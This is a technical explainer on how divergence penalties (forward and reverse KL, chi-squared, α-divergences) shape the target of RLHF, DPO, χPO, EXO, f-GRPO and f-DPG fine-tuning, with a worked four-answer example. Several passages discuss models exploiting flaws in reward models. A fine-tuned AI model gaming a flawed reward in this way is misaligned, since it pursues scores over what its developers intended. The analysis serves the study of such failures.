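*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for penalties whose slope has an inverse and is undefined at t = 0, assuming the base model gives every output some probability. Under these conditions, no output's probability falls to zero. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon all qualify.

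For KL(π‖a), f(t) = t log t, and its derivative is log t + 1. The inverse of this derivative is an exponential, so the target is again the tilted distribution, with λ absorbed into Z.

For KL(a‖π), f(t) is −log t and its slope is −1/t. Setting −1/t equal to (r(y) − λ)/β gives

π(y) = β a(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ must be larger than the highest reward. In the four-answer example λ is about 1.31. Each correct answer's probability grows by a factor of 0.5/0.31, or 1.62, and the wrong answer's shrinks by a factor of 0.38.

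For the chi-squared divergence with f(t) = (t−1)²/2, the slope is t − 1, so the factor is 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β, which increases linearly with the reward. If a low reward makes this negative, the output gets probability zero. When no output's factor is negative, λ is the base model's average reward. In the example, λ is 0.5, so each correct answer's probability doubles and the wrong answer's becomes exactly zero.

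The table compares the three penalties at β = 0.5 for two base models.

| Penalty | Optimal π(y) | Validity if the base model is right 50% of the time | Validity if it is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖a) | a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| KL(a‖π) | β a(y) / (λ − r(y)) | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chi-squared | a(y) (1 + (r(y) − λ)/β), or 0 if negative | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The order reverses between the two columns, so no penalty is strictest in general. Removing all wrong answers doubles the probability of the correct ones if the base model is right half the time, but multiplies it by ten if the base model is right 10% of the time. The chi-squared penalty grows with the square of the change, so it is very large for a tenfold increase. KL(a‖π) mainly penalises pushing an output's probability toward zero and does not directly penalise raising it.

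The three penalties give different results only when they are weak enough for the model to move far from the base model. At β = 5, all three penalties give the first base model a validity of 0.55, because their functions f have the same curvature at t = 1. The curvatures match only because the chi-squared formula includes a factor of one-half. Some papers, including Wu and colleagues', omit this factor, which has the same effect as doubling β and would lower the 1.00 in the table to 0.75.

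The penalties again imply different targets when β is small. With β = 0.1 and a base model that is right half the time, the wrong answer has probability 0.00005 under KL(π‖a) but 0.048 under KL(a‖π). The chi-squared optimum is exactly the filtered distribution whenever β is no larger than the base model's validity, though a softmax model can only approximate it because softmax can't assign zero probability to wrong answers.

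The penalties differ most on rare outputs with very high rewards. Suppose the base model produces some text once in a million samples, and a flaw in the reward model gives it a reward of 2. At β = 0.5, the optimal probability of this text is about 4 in a million under chi-squared, 13 in a million under KL(π‖a), and 62% under KL(a‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the base model never produces the output. KL(a‖π) then doesn't directly penalize the output, so the optimal distribution can give it some probability if its reward is high enough.

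One reason to use chi-squared is that the reward may be flawed. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL(π‖a) is too weak to prevent models from exploiting reward errors. Their method for learning from preferences combines KL(π‖a) with chi-squared.

### Answers with equal rewards

In all three formulas, the factor applied to an output depends only on its reward. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, as they did under filtering and tilting. Under KL(a‖π), the correct answers in the example get probabilities of 0.49, 0.24 and 0.08. The ratio is again 6 to 3 to 1, and changing β doesn't alter it. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to argue that such penalties often specify a narrow target from the outset.

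Total variation is an exception because its slope jumps from −½ to ½ at t = 1 and has no inverse. Each unit of probability moved from the wrong answer to a correct one raises the reward by 1 and the weighted penalty by β, so the optimum moves all of the wrong answer's probability if β is below 1 and none if β is above 1. When β is below 1, any split of the moved probability among the correct answers is optimal, so the penalty doesn't determine a unique target.

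Adding an entropy bonus also changes the proportions. If the objective includes η times the tuned model's entropy alongside the KL(π‖a) penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to

a(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The exponent on a(y) is below one, which flattens the base model's distribution. With β and η both at 0.5, the correct answers get probabilities of 0.39, 0.27 and 0.16, and the wrong answer gets 0.18, up from 0.12 without the bonus. This increase could be much larger for a language model, because flattening also shifts probability towards the enormous number of texts to which the base model gives very low probability.

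### Penalties, hard limits and early stopping

A developer can also set a maximum divergence and maximise the reward within it, instead of subtracting a penalty. *GeMPO* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with diffusion models, derives the optimum for this case. This optimum has the same form as the penalised one, except that β is replaced by a multiplier whose value depends on the limit. In the four-answer example, a KL limit of 0.33 would give the same tilted distribution as a penalty with β = 0.5.

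Early stopping, which ends training once the model has drifted a set distance from the base model, implies a less precise target. It limits the divergence but does not guarantee that the model has the highest reward available at that distance. This may matter little in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with early stopping. In the experiments it cites, the penalties raised the reward model's score at the same KL divergence but did not improve true reward.

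### A penalty and a distance to a target are different things

Fine-tuning can use a divergence D(π‖a) to penalize the model π for moving away from the base model a, and the choice of divergence then helps determine the target. It can also use a divergence D(π‖p) to measure how far the model is from a fixed target p. In that case, changing the divergence affects the path of training and the errors of a model that can't reach the target, but it doesn't change the target.

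Suppose a model can represent every distribution over the four answers. If we fix the tilted distribution as its target, minimising either forward or reverse KL gives a validity of 0.88. If we instead switch the penalty from KL(π‖a) to KL(a‖π), the optimal model's validity falls to 0.81, even with perfect training.

The two uses are easy to confuse because, by the identity at the start of this section, penalising KL(π‖a) is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖p), which is the same kind of divergence with a different second argument. Penalising KL(a‖π) is not likewise equivalent to minimising forward KL to some target, so it does not necessarily inherit forward KL's tendency to cover everything the target contains.

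GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this is false. Suppose the penalised objective did match forward KL to some fixed target h. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is r(y) + β a(y)/π(y), while that of −KL(h‖π) is h(y)/π(y). They would have to agree up to a scale factor c and a constant k, the latter because the probabilities must sum to one. Solving for h gives

h(y) = c β a(y) + (c r(y) + k) π(y)

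Unless every output has the same reward, h depends on π, so h isn't a fixed target. The objective still has a well-defined optimum, but training doesn't approach that optimum by reducing forward KL.

Each penalty does come with its own measure of distance from its optimum. Under the chi-squared penalty, if no output's probability had to be set to zero, a model π scores below the optimum p by

β Σ (π(y) − p(y))² / (2a(y))

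This differs from the chi-squared divergence from p, which would have p(y) in the denominator. Under the penalty KL(π‖a), the corresponding shortfall is β KL(π‖p), so in that case the penalty and the distance are both KL divergences.

Papers that mention "f-divergence" fine-tuning can therefore be solving different problems. Go and colleagues minimise an f-divergence to a fixed target, whereas Wu and colleagues use one as a penalty and point out the difference. The penalty in the code can also differ from the one intended. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning models, may in effect have estimated forward KL when its developers intended reverse KL. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight samples so that the gradient matches the intended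 penalty.

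## Learning the target from pairwise preferences

People can usually compare two responses more easily than they can score one, so RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can skip both steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The method, DPO, targets the same tilted distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty.

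### From comparisons to rewards

Both methods need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. The win probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. The model also assumes that one reward explains all the choices, which rules out cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

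### Turning the tilted formula around

The tilted distribution gives a probability for each response once we know the reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p(y)/a(y) ) + β log Z

This isn't yet useful, because Z is too expensive to compute. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO puts the model π in place of p and trains it to predict the choices. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

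loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺)/a(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻)/a(y⁻) ) )

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the difference in reward that the model's probabilities imply. Training needs only the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate responses during training.

In the four-answer example, the base model gives 0.3 to the most common correct answer and 0.5 to the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, labellers choose the correct answer 73.1% of the time. Before training, π equals a, so the margin is 0 and the model predicts an even split. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives 0.53 to the correct answer and 0.12 to the wrong one. Their log-ratios to the base model are 0.57 and −1.43, so the margin is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the predicted rate is also 73.1%.

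The gradient shows why training settles there. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At a margin of 1, the 73.1% of labels that favour the correct answer each have weight 0.269 and the other 26.9% each have weight 0.731, so their effects cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights can make the model degenerate.

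This balance depends on having many labels for the same comparison. If each pair has only one label, a sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening every margin, whatever the value of β. How far the model moves then depends partly on when training stops.

The loss also doesn't determine the probability of either response. If both probabilities fall tenfold, the margin stays the same, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. If comparisons linked all four answers, the margins would determine the whole distribution, since the probabilities must sum to one, but no dataset comes close to linking all possible texts.

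### How well DPO worked

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They made 22 training runs across several methods, using GPT-2-large on movie reviews with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence from the base model, even against PPO runs that used the true reward directly. Because DPO and PPO have the same objective, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO's more efficient optimisation.

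The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons, though they agreed with one another on only 65% of them. In dialogue, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model tuned with DPO did about as well as drawing 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

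The model a in the DPO loss is usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and this earlier stage also changes the target. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that nothing in the ordinary loss for that stage keeps the model near its pretrained starting point. To compensate, they lowered the learning rate in experiments with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The largest gain they report is an increase in the win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%.

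### Other penalties

The same rearrangement works for some other penalties. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, start from the optimum for an f-divergence penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β f'( π(y)/a(y) ) + constant

The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the new loss, f-DPO, is the DPO loss with f' in place of the logarithm. f' must have an inverse and be undefined at zero, as in the general formula for the optimum. If a response's optimal probability could be exactly zero, its reward would need an extra term that wouldn't cancel. Both KL directions, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs meet these conditions, but total variation and chi-squared don't.

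The table shows how much two changes add to the margin before multiplying by β. Here t is the ratio π(y)/a(y), which starts at 1.

| Penalty | Replaces log t | Chosen response becomes ten times as likely | Rejected response falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖a), ordinary DPO | log t | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2t/(1+t)) | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√t) | 1.4 | 4.3 |
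| KL(a‖π) | −1/t | 0.90 | 9.0 |

Under KL(a‖π), raising the probability of the chosen response can add at most 1 to the margin, while lowering the probability of the rejected response can add much more.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Their accuracy is apparently the share of test comparisons in which the tuned model ranks the chosen response higher, so guessing would score 50%. They measured diversity on 25 responses per prompt, partly by distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Their α runs in the opposite direction, so the table gives converted values.

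| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖a) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| KL(a‖π) | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen–Shannon lowers accuracy very little but adds little diversity. The penalties that add more diversity lower accuracy by at least five points, and KL(a‖π) leaves it not far above guessing. The targets give some reason to expect this, because all these penalties keep equally good responses in their original proportions and so can't add variety among the best ones. A penalty that leaves more probability on low-reward responses increases diversity partly by keeping worse responses.

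The penalties may also have differed in strength. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every f-DPO run in their sentiment experiments. If they used a single value here too, some of the gap could come from how far each model moved rather than from the shape of the penalty.

They also prove that a small divergence from the base model limits how much tuning can damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If the divergence is measured by KL, the average calibration error can grow by at most 2√(2 KL). Since that error can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 0.125. The PPO runs of Rafailov and colleagues had KL targets between 3 and 12, well above that threshold.

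### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody labels the new responses that the model comes to favour. Huang et al. (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this setting. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which changes log t in the DPO loss to t + log t. It also clips very large margins. Even a small weight on the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the rearrangement needs.

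With this loss, a tenfold increase in the chosen response's probability adds 11.3 to the margin before multiplying by β, compared with 2.3 under DPO. A large reward therefore requires a much smaller change in probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal model under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, compared with roughly 11 under the combined penalty.

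The case for chi-squared rests on how reward errors carry over to a new model. Let e(y) be the size of the reward error on response y. Training on base-model samples keeps the error small on average under a, but what matters is the average under π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ √( Σ π(y)²/a(y) ) × √( Σ a(y) e(y)² )

The sum under the first root is the concentrability C(π), which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the base model. KL divergence does not control the error in a comparable way. If tuning raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but C(π) is about 101, so the bound on the reward error is about ten times as large as it was for the base model.

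Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four responses. In one version of their example, the base model gives 0.5 to a safe response with reward 0.5 and 0.49 to a poor one with reward 0. Two rare responses have probability 0.005 each. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. In a dataset of 100 comparisons, neither rare response appears about 13% of the time. If the learner then guesses wrong, the results at β = 0.1 are:

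- Base model, unchanged: average true reward 0.26
- KL penalty: 0.60 of the probability on the bad rare response, average true reward 0.20
- KL plus chi-squared: 0.03 on the bad rare response, average true reward 0.47

Raising β to about 0.2 brings the KL model to 0.42, but no value of β brings it to 0.47. At β = 0.1, the KL model also lowers the probability of both responses in the dataset, with the safe one falling from 0.5 to 0.40. Several research groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

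The combined penalty protects against a wrong guess by the learner. When the learner guesses right, the KL model scores 0.80 and the model with the combined penalty only 0.50. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, they average 0.50 and 0.48. In real text, bad rare responses probably far outnumber excellent ones, which would make caution more useful than it is here.

The formal guarantee compares χPO's result with any other model q. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO's average true reward falls short of q's by at most a constant times

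V exp(2R) √( C(q) log(N/δ) / n )

R is the largest possible reward, V limits the reward differences that the models can imply, N is the number of models training could produce, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C(q) is important because it makes the amount of data needed depend on how well the base model's samples represent q, whereas for DPO that amount depends on the worst model that training could produce.

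The guarantee assumes that:

- the pairs come from the base model, and choices follow Bradley–Terry;
- some setting of the parameters reproduces the optimum under the combined penalty;
- training finds the best fit to the data.

The second assumption rules out misspecification. The best β also depends on C(q), which a developer wouldn't know, although a weaker guarantee holds without that knowledge. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, log N is about 31 billion, so the formula can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect. It is better evidence about which penalty scales well. Huang and colleagues prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on C(q).

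### Which divergence DPO minimises

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO approaches its target in the wrong direction. RLHF minimises reverse KL to the tilted distribution, while DPO, they claim, minimises forward KL. Their argument uses a version of DPO with K responses drawn from the base model and a reward model to score them. It compares two lists of probabilities:

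wᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/β)

mᵢ = ( π(yᵢ)/a(yᵢ) ) / Σⱼ ( π(yⱼ)/a(yⱼ) )

The first list, w, shows how the target would share probability among the K responses, and the second, m, shows how the model would. This version of DPO minimises KL(w‖m), and as K grows its gradient approaches that of KL(p‖π). The paper's own method, EXO (efficient exact optimisation), minimises KL(m‖w) instead, and its gradient approaches that of KL(π‖p). Any f-divergence between the lists could replace KL, since it would also be smallest when they agree.

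When Wang and colleagues associate DPO with reverse KL, they are referring to the penalty KL(π‖a), while Ji and colleagues are referring to the distance to the target during training. The dispute therefore matters only under misspecification.

The forward-KL result also applies to ordinary DPO less directly than the claim suggests. Ordinary DPO uses two responses and one label rather than a large K, and it multiplies the model's log-ratio by β instead of dividing the reward by β. Because of the second difference, even for large K the forward KL would compare the base model tilted by exp(r(y)) with a distribution proportional to π(y)^β a(y)^(1−β), rather than p with π.

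Experiments do show a difference. Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries that human labellers had chosen:

| Training signal | DPO | EXO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 30.5% | 55.0% | not applicable |
| Reward model | 41.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% |

The second row better isolates the effect of the divergence's direction, because DPO and EXO use the same scores and hyperparameters there. In the first row, their labels also differ. EXO's divergence would be infinite if a label gave the rejected response zero probability, so EXO replaces 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε.

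With this smoothing, minimising the pairwise loss gives a margin of (2c − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε) when labellers choose one response with frequency c. For the 73.1% preference above, the margin is 1.02 at ε = 0.1 and 2.12 at ε = 0.01, while DPO recovers the correct value of 1. The "exact" in EXO's name therefore applies to the version with a reward model and many samples, not to training on pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that DPO uses the wrong direction. Its version of the pairwise EXO loss has a reversed sign and would train the model toward the rejected response.

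### Alignment as separating two distributions

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, interpret preference training without starting from a penalty. They treat the chosen responses as samples from one distribution, D⁺, and the rejected responses as samples from another, D⁻. Many preference losses, they argue, estimate an f-divergence between the two. The general loss is

loss = −(average of g(s) over D⁺) + (average of f\*(g(s)) over D⁻)

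where s is the familiar β log(π(y)/a(y)), g is an increasing function, and f\* is the convex conjugate of f, meaning f\*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t. The lowest possible loss is −D_f(D⁺‖D⁻). A model reaches it by giving high values of s to responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected.

For the KL version, with g(s) = s, the best model is proportional to

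a(y) × ( D⁺(y)/D⁻(y) )^(1/β)

This is close to the tilted distribution but not the same. Suppose labellers compare random pairs from the four-answer example, choosing at random when the rewards are equal. Correct answers then make up 61.6% of the chosen responses and 38.4% of the rejected ones. At β = 0.5, the resulting validity is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the tilted distribution.

The new algorithm, f-GRPO, extends this to tasks with rewards but no preference pairs. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the current model. It treats those with above-average rewards as the chosen responses and those with below-average rewards as the rejected ones.

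Haldar and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, each round under their recommended functions g produces the base model restricted to responses with rewards above the previous round's average. With a pass-or-fail reward, the first round gives the filtered distribution. With graded rewards, the average keeps rising until only the highest-reward responses remain. Neither β nor the choice of f affects the result in this ideal case, so unlike in RLHF, β doesn't control the trade-off between reward and closeness to the base model.

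A hybrid, f-HAL, adds the preference loss to the f-GRPO loss. Haldar and colleagues report that f-GRPO improves on GRPO in mathematical reasoning, and that f-HAL reduces the exploitation of flawed reward models in safety training. Their theory doesn't explain the second result, because their proof that f-HAL raises the average reward assumes that a less preferred response never gets a higher reward. That assumption fails precisely where a model exploits a reward model.

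## Training toward the target by sampling

DPO and related methods train on responses collected in advance. A developer who has a formula for the target can instead sample new texts from the model and score them. For a filter, the score is P(y) = a(y)v(y), and computing it takes one pass through the base model and one run of the verifier. Sampling from the target usually takes too much computation, so the methods below sample from another model and correct for the difference.

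### The distributional policy gradient

The only part of the forward KL that depends on the model is −Σ p(y) log π(y), so

∇ KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(y) ∇ log π(y)

This is an average over texts from the target. To turn it into an average over texts from some other distribution q, multiply and divide each term by q(y):

∇ KL(p‖π) = −Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × ∇ log π(y)

The two sums are equal as long as q can produce every text that the target can. If q is π, the model being trained, this is the distributional policy gradient (DPG) of Parshakova and colleagues, in which p(y)/π(y) replaces the reward.

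Suppose training has raised the validity of the four-answer model from 0.5 to 0.9, but has also made it favour the most common correct answer:

| Answer | Base a | Target p | Model π | p/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct, common | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Correct, less common | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3.75 |
| Correct, rare | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |

Subtracting 1 from every ratio makes the direction of the average step easier to see and, for reasons given below, doesn't change the step itself. The four weights become −1, −0.25, +2.75 and +4. The common answer is correct, but its weight is negative because the model produces it too often. The two answers that the model produces too rarely get large positive weights. A binary reward can't distinguish between correct answers in this way. Subtracting its average of 0.9 gives wrong answers a weight of −0.9 and every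 correct answer +0.1, however rare.

The average push on each answer is its DPG weight times the probability that the model produces it: −0.1, −0.2, +0.22 and +0.08. These values equal p − π, so the push shrinks toward zero as the model approaches the target.

### Pseudo-rewards for other divergences

Go and colleagues proved that every f-divergence has a training step of this form. For a text that the target can produce, the divergence contains the term p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)). Its gradient is f'(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y), and ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y). For a text that the target excludes, the divergence contains π(y) times a constant, and that constant is the value f' approaches as its argument grows without limit. Both cases therefore fit one formula:

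∇ D_f(π‖p) = Σ π(y) f'( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇ log π(y)

Training steps against the gradient to reduce the divergence, so the pseudo-reward is −f'(π(y)/p(y)). The theorem requires either that the model can always produce every text the target can, or that the set of texts the model can produce never changes. A softmax model meets both conditions because it gives every text nonzero probability. Go and colleagues call the resulting algorithm f-DPG.

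| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Value where p(y) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | −∞ |
| Total variation | +0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | −log 2, about −0.69 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | ((p/π)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α) | −1/(1 − α) |

The last row comes from *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), where the target is a filter that keeps only correct mathematical proofs. As α approaches 0, the row's formula becomes p/π − 1, which equals −1 where the target is zero. The first row has p/π, which equals 0 there, but both formulas describe forward KL. Adding c(t − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged and shifts every pseudo-reward by the same constant, which has no effect on the average step.

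Unlike the average of an ordinary reward, the average of a pseudo-reward doesn't measure progress. Under forward KL, the pseudo-reward is p/π, and its average over the model's own texts is Σ p(y), which is 1 whether the model is good or bad. To track progress, developers have to estimate the divergence separately.

In the drifted example, subtracting the average pseudo-reward gives these weights:

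| Training signal | Wrong | Common | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1.00 | −0.25 | +2.75 | +4.00 |
| α = 0.5 | −1.79 | −0.05 | +2.09 | +2.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.61 | −0.05 | +0.95 | +1.18 |
| Total variation | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| α = 0.999, multiplied by 1 − α | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Binary reward | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With total variation, the signal depends only on whether the model produces an answer too often or too rarely. At α = 0.999, the signal is almost the same as a binary reward, because any positive ratio raised to the power 0.001 is close to 1.

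Reverse KL needs a target without zeros, such as the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1 that target is very close to the filtered one, yet the weights are −6.83 for the wrong answer, +0.57 for the common answer, and +2.18 and +2.47 for the other two. The common answer now has a positive weight, although the model already produces it 80% of the time and the target only 60%. The wrong answer's pseudo-reward is so low that it pulls the average below the pseudo-reward of every other answer, which makes their weights positive.

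### One step of the algorithm

An f-DPG step has six parts:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the current model.
2. Compute P(y), the target's unnormalised score, for each text.
3. Update the estimate of Z.
4. Compute the pseudo-reward from the ratio P(y)/(Z π(y)).
5. Subtract a baseline. The result is called the advantage.
6. Move the parameters along the advantage times ∇ log π(y), averaged over the batch.

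The last step of the algorithm printed in Go and colleagues' paper adds f', but it must subtract f' to reduce the divergence. Implementing the step as printed will train the model away from the target.

### Estimating Z

Importance weighting also gives Z, because Z = Σ P(y) = Σ π(y) × P(y)/π(y), so the average of P(y)/π(y) over texts sampled from the model is an unbiased estimate of Z. In the drifted example, this ratio is 0 for the wrong answer and 0.375, 1.875 and 2.5 for the correct ones. Weighted by the model's probabilities, these average to 0.5, the correct value of Z. The identity holds for any model that can produce everything the target can, so Go and colleagues keep a running average over all the texts sampled since training began, even though the model changes throughout.

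The effect of an error in Z depends on the divergence. Under reverse KL, the error adds the same constant to every pseudo-reward, and the baseline removes it. Under forward KL and the α-divergences, it multiplies every advantage by the same factor, which only changes the size of the step. Under total variation, it can reverse the direction of the step. If the estimate in the example fell from 0.5 to below 0.375, the common answer's ratio would rise above 1 and its pseudo-reward would jump from −0.5 to +0.5.

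Go and colleagues compared estimated and exact values of Z on a target that favours the word "amazing", where the exact value can be calculated from how often the base model uses the word. The estimates converged to the exact value, and models trained with estimated Z did not differ significantly from those trained with exact Z.

### Baselines

Subtracting a constant B, called a baseline, from the pseudo-rewards reduces the noise in the step without changing its average. The average is unchanged because Σ π(y) B ∇ log π(y) equals B times the gradient of Σ π(y), and that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For forward KL the natural choice is 1, the average pseudo-reward, which Go and colleagues credit to Korbak and colleagues. In the drifted example it lowers the mean squared weight from 2.08 to 1.08. For the other divergences, Go and colleagues use a moving average of recent pseudo-rewards.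 Baselines helped every version they tested, reverse KL most of all, probably because its negative pseudo-rewards can be very large.

The effect is greatest near the target. When π equals p, every text has the same pseudo-reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model stops changing. Total variation is again an exception, because its pseudo-reward jumps where π equals p, so even tiny differences between the two produce full-sized updates.

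Kruszewski and colleagues draw several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average pseudo-reward of the others. Including the response's own pseudo-reward in the average, as GRPO does, is technically biased, but with a fixed number of responses it only shrinks all advantages by the same factor (3/4 for four responses).

### Training on many prompts

When the model is given prompts, Go and colleagues minimise the average divergence over those prompts. Each prompt has its own target and its own normalising constant Z. If the target is defined by a filter, Z is the probability that the base model's output for that prompt passes the filter.

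The choice of divergence affects how much training concentrates on hard problems, even before any answers have become over-represented. At the first step the model is still the base model, so every correct response to a given prompt has the same ratio p/π, namely 1/Z, and no divergence can favour one over another. But the ratio differs between prompts. If the base model solves one problem half the time and another once in a hundred attempts, the ratios are 2 and 100. Under forward KL, a success on the harder problem therefore counts fifty times as much. At α = 0.5 it counts about seven times as much, and at α = 0.999 the two count almost equally.

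### Clipping in α-DPG

Large ratios make training noisy. Suppose the drifted model's probability for the rare answer had fallen to 0.0001. Its ratio would be 1,000, but a batch of 512 texts would contain it only about 5% of the time. Most steps would include no correction, and an occasional step would include a very large one.

The α-DPG algorithm of Kruszewski and colleagues drops the factor 1/(1 − α) and caps the rest:

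pseudo-reward = min( (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, M )

They set M to 10 and report that training without the cap is unstable for α of about 0.5 or below. The cap applies to ratios above 11 at α = 0, above 121 at α = 0.5 and above 14,641 at α = 0.75. For the rare answer with a ratio of 1,000, the cap lowers the forward-KL weight from 999 to 10, so the model recovers that answer about a hundred times more slowly.

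Clipping leaves the target unchanged. The capped pseudo-reward still never rises as π/p grows, so it corresponds to another convex function and therefore to another f-divergence, which also reaches zero only at p. But clipping limits the penalty for losing part of the target. Forward KL becomes infinite if the model stops producing some text that the target contains. With M = 10, the penalty for dropping that text is at most its target probability times log 11 (about 2.4).

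Whether the cap ever applies depends on how Z is estimated. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z for each problem from four responses, with a minimum of 0.0001 in case all of them fail. If only those four responses enter the estimate, their ratios average to exactly 1, so none can exceed 4 and a cap of 10 never applies. The reported instability is then hard to explain unless the unstable runs estimated Z from other samples. By the same arithmetic, four identical correct responses each get a ratio of 1 and a pseudo-reward of zero. The drifted model would produce four copies of the common answer 41% of the time. Precomputing Z from 128 base-model samples gave no clear improvement.

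Kruszewski and colleagues also split the α-divergence to a filtered target into two parts. Write ρ for the model's validity and π⁺ for the model restricted to its correct outputs. Then

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − ρ^α) / (α(1 − α)) + ρ^α D_α(π⁺‖p)

The first part depends only on how often the model is wrong, and the second mostly on the proportions of its correct answers. For the drifted model they are:

| α | Wrong outputs | Wrong proportions |
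|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.19 |

When α is near 0, the divergence comes mainly from the model's narrowness, and at α = 0.99 it comes almost entirely from the 10% of answers that are still wrong. As α approaches 1, the part due to wrong answers grows without limit while the part due to narrowness stays finite, so minimising the divergence becomes nearly the same as maximising the success rate.

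### Whose texts to train on

DPG can train on texts sampled from a model other than the one being trained. Khalifa and colleagues sample from a separate model q, which starts as the base model, and weight each text by P(y)/q(y). They periodically compare the two models and replace q with a copy of the trained model if the trained model has a lower forward KL from the target. This prevents bad updates to the trained model from making the sampling model worse.

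The drifted model would pass this check because its forward KL is 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the base model. If the rare answer's probability had fallen to 0.0001 and the less common answer had gained the difference, the forward KL would be 0.85 and q would stay the same. The method requires keeping a second model in memory, so Kruszewski and colleagues chose clipping instead.
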